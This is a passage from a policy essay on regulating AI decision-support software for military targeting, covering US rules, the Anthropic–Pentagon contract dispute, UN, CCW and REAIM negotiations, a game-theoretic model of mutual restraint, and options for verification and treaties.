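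Decision support narrows the disagreement, because a person formally decides on each target and both camps could say that control exists. Existing law still seems to require some judgment, even on the American view. Proportionality requires somebody to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and an officer who signs a list of 200 targets without reading it has not done this. The law does not settle how much judgment is required, and no treaty sets a minimum time per target, a required number of independent sources, or a right to see the raw data.

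### What national rules add

National rules could supply those details, but the best-known one does not. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems but not decision support. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive also does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones. According to Just Security, it is unclear how the directive applies to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps.

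In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 5, 2026), President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. Trump did not specifically ask for the update to cover decision support.

Other parts of the same memorandum might matter more. Trump ordered a policy on the use of AI in national security systems generally, including reporting requirements, within 90 days, and standard methods for testing such AI within 120 days. Both could apply to targeting software. The memorandum also rescinded the previous administration's memorandum and its attached guidance, which shows how quickly national rules can disappear.

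The memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI, according to an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations by Nguyen and Horowitz. This makes sense for the decision to attack, because somebody in command must be responsible for it. It is a weaker check on the software, because the officers who want faster targeting would also judge whether it is safe.

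Congress has added a duty to assess AI models. Section 1533 of the 2026 defense authorization act directs a team drawn from different parts of the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for doing so. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing in the meantime, particularly for systems that contribute to decisions about using force. A common framework would make it easier to compare a new model with the one it replaces. The assessment would also have to cover the people using the model, because a model can pass every test and still go to a targeting cell where nobody has time to question its output.

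The Pentagon also has six principles for responsible AI, issued in a 2021 memo. They emphasize oversight, verification and monitoring, and apply to AI well beyond weapons. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of more than 300 Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after it entered service.

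Most of the ten projects had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, but some were at an early stage, and ten are too few to support a percentage for the whole department. The staffing figures are more worrying. The office that helps manage education on the principles received permission in 2023 to hire 10 people and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles are in a memo, not a department instruction, so project managers can treat them as advice.

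NATO's AI principles, adopted in 2021, have a similar weakness. They include lawfulness, traceability and the ability to detect and stop unintended behavior. They cover decision support because they apply to military AI in general, but they do not specify how many sources an analyst must check.

In proposals to the Danish government, Trabucco and Larsen favor wider use of AI in military command and recommend that the armed forces evaluate each new system against ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. They also recommend an inquiry into whether Danish defense law needs to change before decision-support systems can use civilian data. ALTAI was not written for targeting, so a Danish force that adopted it would still need its own rules for verifying target nominations.

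### Suppliers' terms and the Anthropic dispute

A supplier may write limits into its contract where public rules are incomplete. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how well such limits work. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

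On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would allow the government to exclude it from defense contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger and the other as indispensable. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

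Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism and blocked the government-wide ban. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas cited the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

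The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions, but held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

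For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, while other agencies may use it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse expects it to take this case too (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court appears not to have decided whether to rehear the case by early December.

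The two courts described Anthropic's power over its product differently. Lin found that the usage terms were "a purely contractual limit," which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means, and that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The appeals court relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop the model from performing some tasks. Both descriptions can be true, because training can make a model refuse a request even when its maker has no access to it after delivery.

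Whoever wins the dispute, the terms at issue would have done little to limit decision support, because neither of the two prohibitions seems to cover a system that nominates targets for a person to approve. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, Claude could have read the intercepts, ranked the vehicles and drafted the strike options without breaching either prohibition.

There are still reasons to involve suppliers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company's proposed limits came from knowing how its models behave and fail, and an army that buys a model from outside has less of that knowledge. But whether suppliers should control how the military uses their models is a separate question. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute that a company may criticize the government or decline its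 business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This concern is serious because voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's terms, which the company may also loosen the next time it needs a contract.

The "any lawful use" clause protects civilians only as far as the law is clear. If nobody has settled whether targeting software needs legal review, or how long an officer must look at a target nomination, the Pentagon's own lawyers will decide what the clause permits.

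Competition also weakens the limits that companies set on military use of their AI. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

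A company's terms therefore cannot replace public rules. Suppliers could be more useful if contracts required them to disclose test results, known weaknesses and every change of model. That would leave the choice of lawful uses with the government and give commanders part of what they need to rely on the software reasonably.

### Gaps that national action cannot close

A government could fix much of this alone by reviewing its targeting software, setting a minimum time for checking each nomination, keeping proper logs, and giving its commanders the error rates. To that extent, the objection to new international efforts is right, and a state that has done none of these things has little excuse for waiting for a treaty.

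But one state cannot settle what the law means for the others. If one state decides that Article 36 covers target nomination and its rival decides that it doesn't, both can claim to comply. The more careful state may also worry that its checks put it at a disadvantage. A later government can revoke those checks as easily as Trump revoked the previous guidance, so other states have little reason to slow down in return.

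When allies fight together, an officer from one country may receive a target that another country's software nominated, without access to the model or the intelligence behind it. National rules can require the officer to refuse the target, but they cannot compel the ally to hand over the evidence, so the two governments need an agreement on sharing it.

Because legal reviews are secret, armies may also repeat each other's mistakes. As more countries buy the same products, a flaw that one buyer discovers may be present in several other headquarters. Article 36 does not oblige the buyer to warn them, though its contract with the supplier might.

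The law helps least in a crisis between states that are not yet fighting. Humanitarian law governs how forces conduct attacks. The UN Charter restricts when a state may use force, but has no rules on how a government should check a warning before concluding that an attack is coming. A state can improve its own analysis, but it cannot stop a rival's software from mistaking an exercise for an invasion unless the rival will accept notice of the exercise and believe it.

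## International forums and what states have agreed

Every existing forum where governments could negotiate to close these gaps has a serious drawback, and none has produced a binding rule on decision support. The UN General Assembly includes all states but cannot bind them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can produce binding rules, but its members are discussing autonomous weapons, and any one of them can block a decision. The REAIM summits cover military AI as a whole, but most governments at the latest one did not endorse its outcome.

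### The General Assembly

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, so a majority can adopt a disarmament resolution that a great power opposes. These resolutions are only recommendations, however, and the great power can ignore them. Members first debate and vote on the drafts in the Assembly's First Committee, mostly in October and November, then vote again in the full Assembly some weeks later.

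The Netherlands and South Korea led the first UN resolution on military AI in October 2024. The draft lists 22 sponsors, including the United States. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with six abstentions, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against it. In the final version, resolution 79/239, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons. This put decision support on the UN's agenda, but only as one of many military uses of AI.

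Guterres published the results in June 2025 as report A/80/78. Besides the 31 states, 18 other contributors sent submissions, including civil-society groups, researchers and companies. Governments hoped that AI would make military work faster and more accurate, but feared that it would shorten the time for targeting decisions, weaken human control and cause miscalculation. Bruun and colleagues note that many contributors considered these risks particularly serious when AI supports decisions on the use of force. That fairly describes decision support, so the report gives diplomats a good reason to single it out. According to the United Nations summary, however, the report does not prejudice any state's individual position, so no government is committed to its contents.

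Guterres recommended that states take concrete steps toward a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. The Assembly's response, resolution 80/58 of December 1, 2025, was much more modest. It provided for a three-day informal meeting, after which the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, would write a factual summary for the First Committee. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The United States had gone from sponsoring the resolution to opposing it within a year, during which its administration changed.

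The informal exchanges in Geneva from June 15 to 17, 2026, dealt directly with decision support. Klare reports that experts described the Maven Smart System and software that recommends courses of action to commanders. Many participants warned that faster decisions would leave less time for informed judgment and could lead to civilian deaths and unintended escalation.

Participants discussed responses including a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions involved in killing people, and exchanges of information. Taken literally, either the ban or the pledge would end the use of software to nominate people as targets, so armies that already use such software in war are unlikely to accept either. Participants reached no consensus on what to do but largely agreed to keep talking.

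The United States, which has the best-documented system, did not attend. It therefore did not explain how its forces check target nominations, and nobody could question its representatives about Minab.

Most of the states that attended wanted a new UN process open to every country, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. Many saw an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join, as the obvious choice. Several thought such a group should focus on specific topics, such as confidence-building measures, because military AI as a whole would be too broad.

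The third annual resolution, which the First Committee adopted on October 30, 2026, did not go that far. It received 171 votes in favor, six more than the first one received there in 2024. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), an article on the South Korean government's website, reports that this year's version provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. The phrase suggests something more regular than one informal meeting but weaker than a body with a mandate to negotiate. It is unclear how often states would meet or whether they could make recommendations.

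The cautious wording may reflect the timing of the committee's vote, less than three weeks before the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Just Security had pointed out in July that many states would want to know the future of the autonomous-weapons talks before committing to a second process.

It is also unclear whether the full Assembly had voted on the military AI text by December 5. It was adopting disarmament resolutions that week. Echorouk Online's *UN General Assembly Overwhelmingly Adopts Algeria’s Mediterranean Security Resolution* reports a vote on Thursday, December 3, and Xinhua reports the adoption of a Chinese text on peaceful uses of technology on December 4, Beijing time. In 2025 the Assembly adopted more than 60 of the committee's texts on a single day, so it may well have adopted the military AI resolution with these. The result is hardly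 in doubt, because the same states vote in the Assembly and the committee.

### The autonomous-weapons talks

Autonomous weapons reached the UN's agenda in 2013, when Christof Heyns, an independent expert reporting to the Human Rights Council, warned that they might attack civilians. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation recounts this history in an interview with Goldberg, *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. The main talks soon moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts has led them since 2017.

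All states may attend the group's meetings, but only the convention's 128 parties, which include the United States, Russia and China, take part in its decisions. The convention works through protocols, each of which covers a type of weapon, such as landmines or blinding lasers, and legally binds the states that accept it. A protocol on autonomous weapons would bind the major military powers that accepted it, but any of the 128 parties can block one because decisions require consensus.

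By the end of 2025 the group had a draft, which diplomats call the rolling text. It covers how to define autonomous weapons, how humanitarian law applies to them, prohibitions and other rules, and responsibility for their use. Support was growing for banning autonomous weapons that forces cannot use lawfully and restricting the rest, but states had not agreed on which weapons belonged in which category.

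Two disputes about the definition affect what an instrument would cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal," while most other states feared that it would exempt weapons that wound people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets. Most others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that requiring both might make the definition too narrow. On either view, the system must also engage the target without human intervention, so the definition would not cover a program that nominates a building and leaves the attack to a pilot, however much the program influences the pilot's commander.

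Support for an instrument grew during 2025 and 2026. In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 parties that they were ready to move toward negotiations based on the rolling text. According to Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, that autumn's resolution on autonomous weapons received 156 votes in the First Committee. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), mentioned only "future negotiations." The October 2026 resolution received 163 votes in the committee, according to the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

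The Review Conference met in Geneva from November 16, 2026, and ended in the early hours of November 21. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had backed negotiating a binding ban. Although 100 countries would be a majority in the General Assembly, at the conference they needed the consent of every other party, including Russia and the United States. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that activists accused those two countries of blocking stronger language.

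The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. According to Anews, his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that states had missed an opportunity.

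Both reactions are reasonable. The group's previous mandate was to formulate only the elements of an instrument, and now it is supposed to produce the instrument itself. But the parties agreed to "elaborate" a text and avoided saying they would "negotiate" a binding treaty. A government that opposes new law can spend two years improving the draft and then, in 2028, use the consensus rule to stop it from becoming binding, just as it could have in November.

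Decision support seems to fall outside the new mandate, which concerns lethal autonomous weapons systems. The experts could include it only by adopting a much wider definition of those systems than the ones they have discussed, and some of the most powerful parties have pushed for a narrower one.

The talks could still affect decision support, depending on how the experts interpret "without human intervention." They will have to decide whether a commander who signs an unread list of targets has intervened before drones attack them. If they decide that intervention requires a person to assess each target, the instrument would in effect set a standard for how officers approve some targets nominated by a machine. The standard would apply only when a machine carries out the attack, so it would not prevent a pilot from bombing targets on a list the commander had not read.

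Most states in the group endorsed the draft's phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". India and Israel had reservations, partly because they were unsure whether it applied to the design of a weapon as well as its use. If a final text keeps the phrase, diplomats will probably reuse it for decision support, because that is easier than negotiating new wording.

### REAIM and the Political Declaration

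The Netherlands began the REAIM summits in 2023 to widen the discussion of military AI beyond autonomous weapons and to include companies and researchers. Any state may attend except Russia, which the organizers did not invite because of its invasion of Ukraine. Each government decides whether to endorse a summit's text, so no state can block it, and the text is not binding on the states that endorse it.

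The 2023 summit in The Hague was mainly about creating a shared understanding of the subject, according to the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed its general call for responsible use.

The 2024 summit in Seoul produced a "blueprint for action" that described the kinds of risk assessment armies should make and how confidence-building measures might help. It also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. According to TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others*, about 60 countries endorsed it, again including the United States, while roughly 30 others at the summit, among them China, did not.

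At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of 85 participating countries endorsed the outcome. Just Security later counted 39. By either count, the share of participants endorsing fell from about two-thirds in Seoul to less than half. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*, a Ukrainian report that relays Reuters. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Ukraine signed.

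The 2026 text contains 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, thorough testing, and training for the people who use military AI. Several would help with decision support. A targeting cell that tested its software on cases like Minab and trained its analysts to question it would be following the text. But the principles do not specify how much testing or training is enough. Signatories also promise to share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security," and each decides for itself when that condition is met.

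Support fell partly because of the greater detail. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more specific policies. Several delegates said instead that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe made countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. If they are right, the low number is partly a result of bad timing and is weaker evidence of what governments think of the principles. Kenya announced during the Geneva exchanges that it would host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027. That summit could help show how much timing mattered, and holding it in Nairobi may also draw in more African governments.

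From 2023, the United States promoted its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states endorsed it, though Russia and China did not. The declaration is not binding and covers military AI in general, including decision support. It addresses automation bias, one of the central problems, more directly than most international texts do. Endorsing states agree to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to this bias.

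The United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, although Just Security reports that the declaration had gained considerable support among like-minded states. Those states can still keep their promises, but they have lost the country that organized their meetings and has more experience with these systems than most of them do.

### The Security Council and other UN bodies

The 15-member Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto them. It has discussed AI repeatedly but has made no rules for it. Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in 2023, and the United States convened the second in 2024. South Korea convened a high-level debate in September 2025 but did not intend it to produce a decision.

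In another debate in September 2026, the US representative opposed global governance of AI and "shifting responsibility to international organizations," while China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that the opposing position served some major powers' attempt to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*. Both countries have vetoes, so the council is unlikely to regulate targeting software soon. It might still be useful after an incident, because states can ask it to meet within hours.

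The UN Disarmament Commission, in which all UN member states discuss disarmament and make recommendations by consensus, could also have taken up military AI. Many states wanted it to agree in 2026 on recommendations about emerging technologies. The United States opposed the agenda item, and the commission could only meet informally to discuss its working methods.

The research institute UNIDIR cannot make rules, but it has attracted broader support than the forums that can. In June 2026 it opened a center on AI, peace and security in Geneva. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all funded the center. The center planned to launch a forum on military AI in October for governments, companies and researchers, though Geiss was vague about what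 the forum would do. UNIDIR is also writing voluntary guidelines for industry, which could matter for decision support because a few companies supply software to many armies.

### What the main players want

The United States objects to the UN deciding anything about AI. Explaining its vote against resolution 80/58, it described UN attempts to decide how AI develops as "a gross violation of national sovereignty" and warned that innovation would suffer. It also feared a path toward centralized control over the technology and American forces, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. This fear seems exaggerated for a resolution that arranged three days of talks, but it has some basis, because the autonomous-weapons talks also began with informal meetings and now have a mandate to write an instrument.

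President Donald Trump expressed a similar position on November 19, 2026, while the Review Conference was meeting. He told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," Bloomberg reported. He was speaking about AI in general. His remark does not rule out voluntary steps, but it makes it unlikely that his administration would accept a treaty on targeting software.

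The United States refused to discuss military AI in the Disarmament Commission, even though it had a veto there. A wish to avoid being outvoted therefore does not fully explain its choices, though it is consistent with its vote in the General Assembly and its decision not to block the new mandate on autonomous weapons, where it keeps a veto. A promise of consensus might not be enough to bring it into UN talks on military AI. According to Just Security, it has not rejected REAIM in the same way, so the summits may offer a better chance of reaching American officials.

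Russia has also voted against the military AI resolutions, but it attended the Geneva exchanges and submitted a working paper. It would accept a dialogue that was open to all, worked by consensus and included the major powers. It called REAIM "destructive" and described it as an attempt by a small group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on others. Russia proposed using the Disarmament Commission instead. Just Security calls this suggestion perhaps mischievous, because the United States had just prevented that body from meeting formally.

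Advocacy groups think Russia wants to develop its weapons without restrictions, and its opposition to any binding measure supports this view. A consensus rule would let Russia block any measure it disliked. But a majority vote would not change how Russian units use their software, so any rule meant to restrain Russia needs its consent. Majority decisions are more useful for restraining the many states that are now buying such systems and have not yet set their own rules.

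China voted for resolution 80/58, attended the exchanges and supports a new UN process. It says it favors a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. But it abstained on the 2025 resolution about those weapons, insisted on the narrower word "lethal," and endorsed neither the Seoul nor the A Coruña text. According to Just Security, China will probably be cautious about any rule that would limit its current military advantages.

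China's complaints about access to technology help explain these positions. On December 4 its foreign ministry condemned what it called the abuse of export controls and a technological "iron curtain." Many developing countries share the complaint, and they form a majority in the General Assembly but not at a summit that the Netherlands and its partners organize. China therefore has a reason to prefer UN talks whether or not it wants strict rules, so its support for them is weak evidence that it would accept limits on its own decision-support systems.

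The Netherlands and South Korea lead both the REAIM summits and the General Assembly resolutions. They favor small, voluntary steps, partly because they want the major military powers to stay involved. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR defended this approach in Seoul, warning that many countries would not want to engage if the process went "too fast, too soon." But the texts therefore leave the difficult details to each government.

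The sponsors also want to keep up in AI. Brekelmans said that Russia and China were moving very fast, so both progress in AI and work on its responsible use were urgent. He compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government gains by avoiding limits whatever its rivals do, although all would be safer if everyone accepted them. The comparison applies to measures that slow decisions, such as a minimum time for reviewing each target, but less to testing. An army that finds out where its software fails will hit fewer wrong targets and waste fewer missiles, even if its enemy tests nothing.

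States that want a treaty consider voluntary principles too weak and diplomacy too slow. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said at the Review Conference, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Treaty advocates fear that autonomous weapons will become too common to regulate easily. Their opponents reply that existing law is sufficient and that experts should clarify how it applies. Many of the treaty's supporters want binding rules on military AI more generally but have chosen to begin with autonomous weapons. This order is sensible if the first treaty comes soon, but if the talks continue past 2028, rules on decision support could be delayed for years.

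India belongs to none of these camps. At the Geneva exchanges, its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said that humans must remain accountable for the use of force. He also warned that new rules should not deepen technological divides and that the growing number of parallel forums carries a "real risk of fragmentation," according to NDTV's *Decisions On Use of Force "Cannot Be Transferred to Machines"*. Competing texts would let a government endorse whichever is least demanding for it. But a single forum can fail completely if one powerful state blocks it, whereas the REAIM states can go ahead with their principles without the consent of Russia or the United States.

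### How the forums compare

Only the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and the Security Council could produce binding rules, and neither is working on decision support.

| Forum | Coverage of decision support | Legal force | Participation of major powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolutions and exchanges on military AI | Yes, as part of military AI | Recommendations only | In 2025 China voted for, Russia and the United States against; China and Russia attended the 2026 exchanges, the United States did not |
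| Expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Apparently not, except where human approval is so slight that a system counts as autonomous | Undecided; could become a binding protocol | The United States, Russia and China are parties, and each can block a decision |
| REAIM summits | Yes, through general principles on testing, training and command | Voluntary | The United States endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts but not the 2026 text; China endorsed neither the 2024 nor the 2026 text; the organizers did not invite Russia |
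| Political Declaration of 2023 | Yes, including training against automation bias | Voluntary | The United States led it and then suspended its work; Russia and China did not endorse it |
| Security Council | Debates on AI in general, with no decisions | Can bind all UN members | The United States, Russia and China all have vetoes |
| UN Disarmament Commission | Possible, but not on the agenda in 2026 | Recommendations by consensus | Russia proposed using it; the United States opposed discussing emerging technologies there |

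## Proposed international measures and whether they could work

An agreement reached in any of these forums would last only if rival governments gained more by keeping it than by breaking it. A government that makes its officers check every target nomination may save civilians but may also fear losing to an enemy that skips the checks.

### Why rivals may not restrain themselves

Suppose two rival states can each either adopt fast targeting software with little human checking or restrain itself by requiring a real check of every target nomination. The payoffs below are invented, and State A's comes first in each pair.

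| | State B restrains itself | State B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| State A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State A adopts | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by holding back. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by adopting in either case, and B can reason the same way. Both adopt and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back does not help on its own, because each side gains by breaking it.

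Penalties can change the result. If the other side detects a breach with probability q, and detection reduces the cheater's payoff by s, a state that cheats can expect 4 − q × s, while one that keeps the agreement gets 3. Restraint holds when q × s is at least 1. If the other side responds to a breach by adopting too, the cheater's payoff falls from 4 to 2, so s is 2 and the chance of detection must be at least 50 percent. With further penalties, such as lost arms sales, a lower chance of detection would be enough.

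That calculation covers a single decision. If the two states face the same choice every year, and a detected breach ends the agreement for good, a cheater gains 1 this year but risks losing 1 in every later year. If a government values each year at 90 percent of the one before, all later years together are worth nine times this one, so a detection chance of about 11 percent a year is enough to deter cheating. A government that expects war soon may care much less about later years. If it values each year at 60 percent of the one before, the required chance rises to 67 percent. Restraint is therefore hardest to maintain just before a war, when it could protect the most people.

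The payoff of 4 for adopting alone is realistic only if unchecked software is an advantage. Such software may instead lead an army to bomb a school, shoot down its own aircraft or start a clash that nobody wanted. Suppose these dangers reduce the payoff to 2.5. A state that expects its rival to hold back then does better by holding back, but one that expects its rival to adopt will still adopt, because 2 is more than 1. Mutual restraint and mutual adoption can therefore both last, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If the payoff for adopting alone is only 1.5, a likelihood of 40 percent is enough.

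In this second situation, reassurance matters more than punishment, so modest steps such as visits and published procedures can help a lot. Evidence of accidents also helps, because governments act on what they believe the payoffs are. But a government that thinks its engineers are better than everyone else's may still believe in the payoff of 4.

An army benefits from testing its software whatever its rival does, so testing is worthwhile even without a treaty, though the army may need help to do it well.

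### What outsiders could check

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a June 2026 paper by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of a US national laboratory, uses the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to explain why AI is harder to verify than missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts told the two apart with a detector that measured the neutrons they gave off, and US and Soviet experts could agree on what a neutron count meant. No comparable measurement shows whether a model will give dangerous advice, and attempts to read a model's internal workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

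An army can copy a program in minutes and run the copy where no inspector will look, or update it the day after an inspection. The same language model can schedule fuel deliveries and rank targets, so finding it on a military server proves little about how the army uses it. An inspector who saw enough to judge a targeting system would also learn which sensors feed it and perhaps how to deceive it, so a government might refuse inspection even if it was complying.

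Fujimoto and Benz compare military AI to biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because the same research serves medicine and weapons. They expect military AI to be harder still to verify. The comparison is discouraging, since the Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran a large weapons program for years.

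They suggest that states agree on which parts of a system to open to inspection, such as the code, the training data, the logs and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). They also want research on limiting the computing power behind military AI, because inspectors could measure it. Such a limit seems poorly suited to decision support, because armies can adapt civilian models that are already trained, as Russian developers do. A limit on military computing would not cover most of that training.

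How people use the software is easier to check than the software itself. An agreement could require forces to log who approved each target, how long they had the file open and which sources they consulted. To make later tampering detectable, a force could give an outside body a short digital fingerprint of each day's log. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the log's contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the log. After a strike like the one in Minab, investigators could confirm that they had the original log, although it would not show whether an officer who opened an image had looked at it.

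Forces could also show each other training and test records, including how many false targets their reviewers caught in exercises, or invite foreign observers. An army would show observers its best targeting cell on a quiet day. These checks could establish that a force can review targets carefully, but not that it does so in war. They probably fall short of the 50 percent detection rate that deters a determined cheater, but they might still reassure a nervous rival enough to hold back.

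In *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, states at the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul recognized that AI could improve the monitoring of arms control. Software could, for instance, search millions of log entries for approvals that took only seconds. But each side would have to trust that software.

### A treaty, a protocol or a ban

Blanchard and Bruun describe three ways for diplomats to deal with decision support: add it to the talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process for it, or take no specific approach to it. They find all three defensible and think the choice should depend on political appetite. They recommend that states, whichever option they choose, build on the lessons about human oversight from the autonomous-weapons talks. Adding the subject to those talks would use experienced negotiators, but it would give opponents of a treaty another reason for delay.

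A protocol could require states to review targeting software as they review weapons, to keep logs, and to have a person assess each target against at least one source that the software did not process. This would directly address the problem of people approving targets without judging them. The source rule is better than a minimum review time, because a tired officer can wait out the time without assessing the target. The source rule would need an exception for defense against incoming missiles.

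Evidence of compliance would come mainly from national laws, published procedures and, after a disputed strike, the logs. This is weak verification, but treaties on how armies fight often work without inspectors. The 1995 protocol banning blinding laser weapons has no inspection system, and there is no sign that any army has used such weapons on a large scale since. But that ban was easier to keep because armies had little need for the weapons and any blinded soldiers would have been evidence of a breach. A breach of rules on decision support would be harder to detect, because survivors of an air strike cannot tell whether anyone read the target file.

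The United States and Russia would almost certainly object to a protocol on AI decision support. Even on autonomous weapons, where talks are much further along, the United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding arrangement, while the Red Cross and campaigners pressed for a one-year timetable, according to Thanh Niên's *LHQ tranh luận về 'rô bốt sát thủ'*. Existing commitments also get little scrutiny. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that the November conference failed to review how states were implementing the convention, which the UN's disarmament chief called "very unfortunate." A protocol that relied on such reviews would be weak if its parties were unwilling to hold them.

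A ban on particular uses would be simpler to write. The Red Cross, for example, wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or that attack people. States might similarly ban decision-support software that nominates individuals as targets based on patterns in their contacts and movements, the use that gives reviewers the least to check. Armies fighting groups without uniforms would reply that they have few other ways to find members. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether software or an analyst had put a name on a list, and much of what the public knows about Lavender comes from officers who chose to talk. Analysts might also keep using the same crude signs by hand, as the Israeli reservists who searched Facebook reportedly did.

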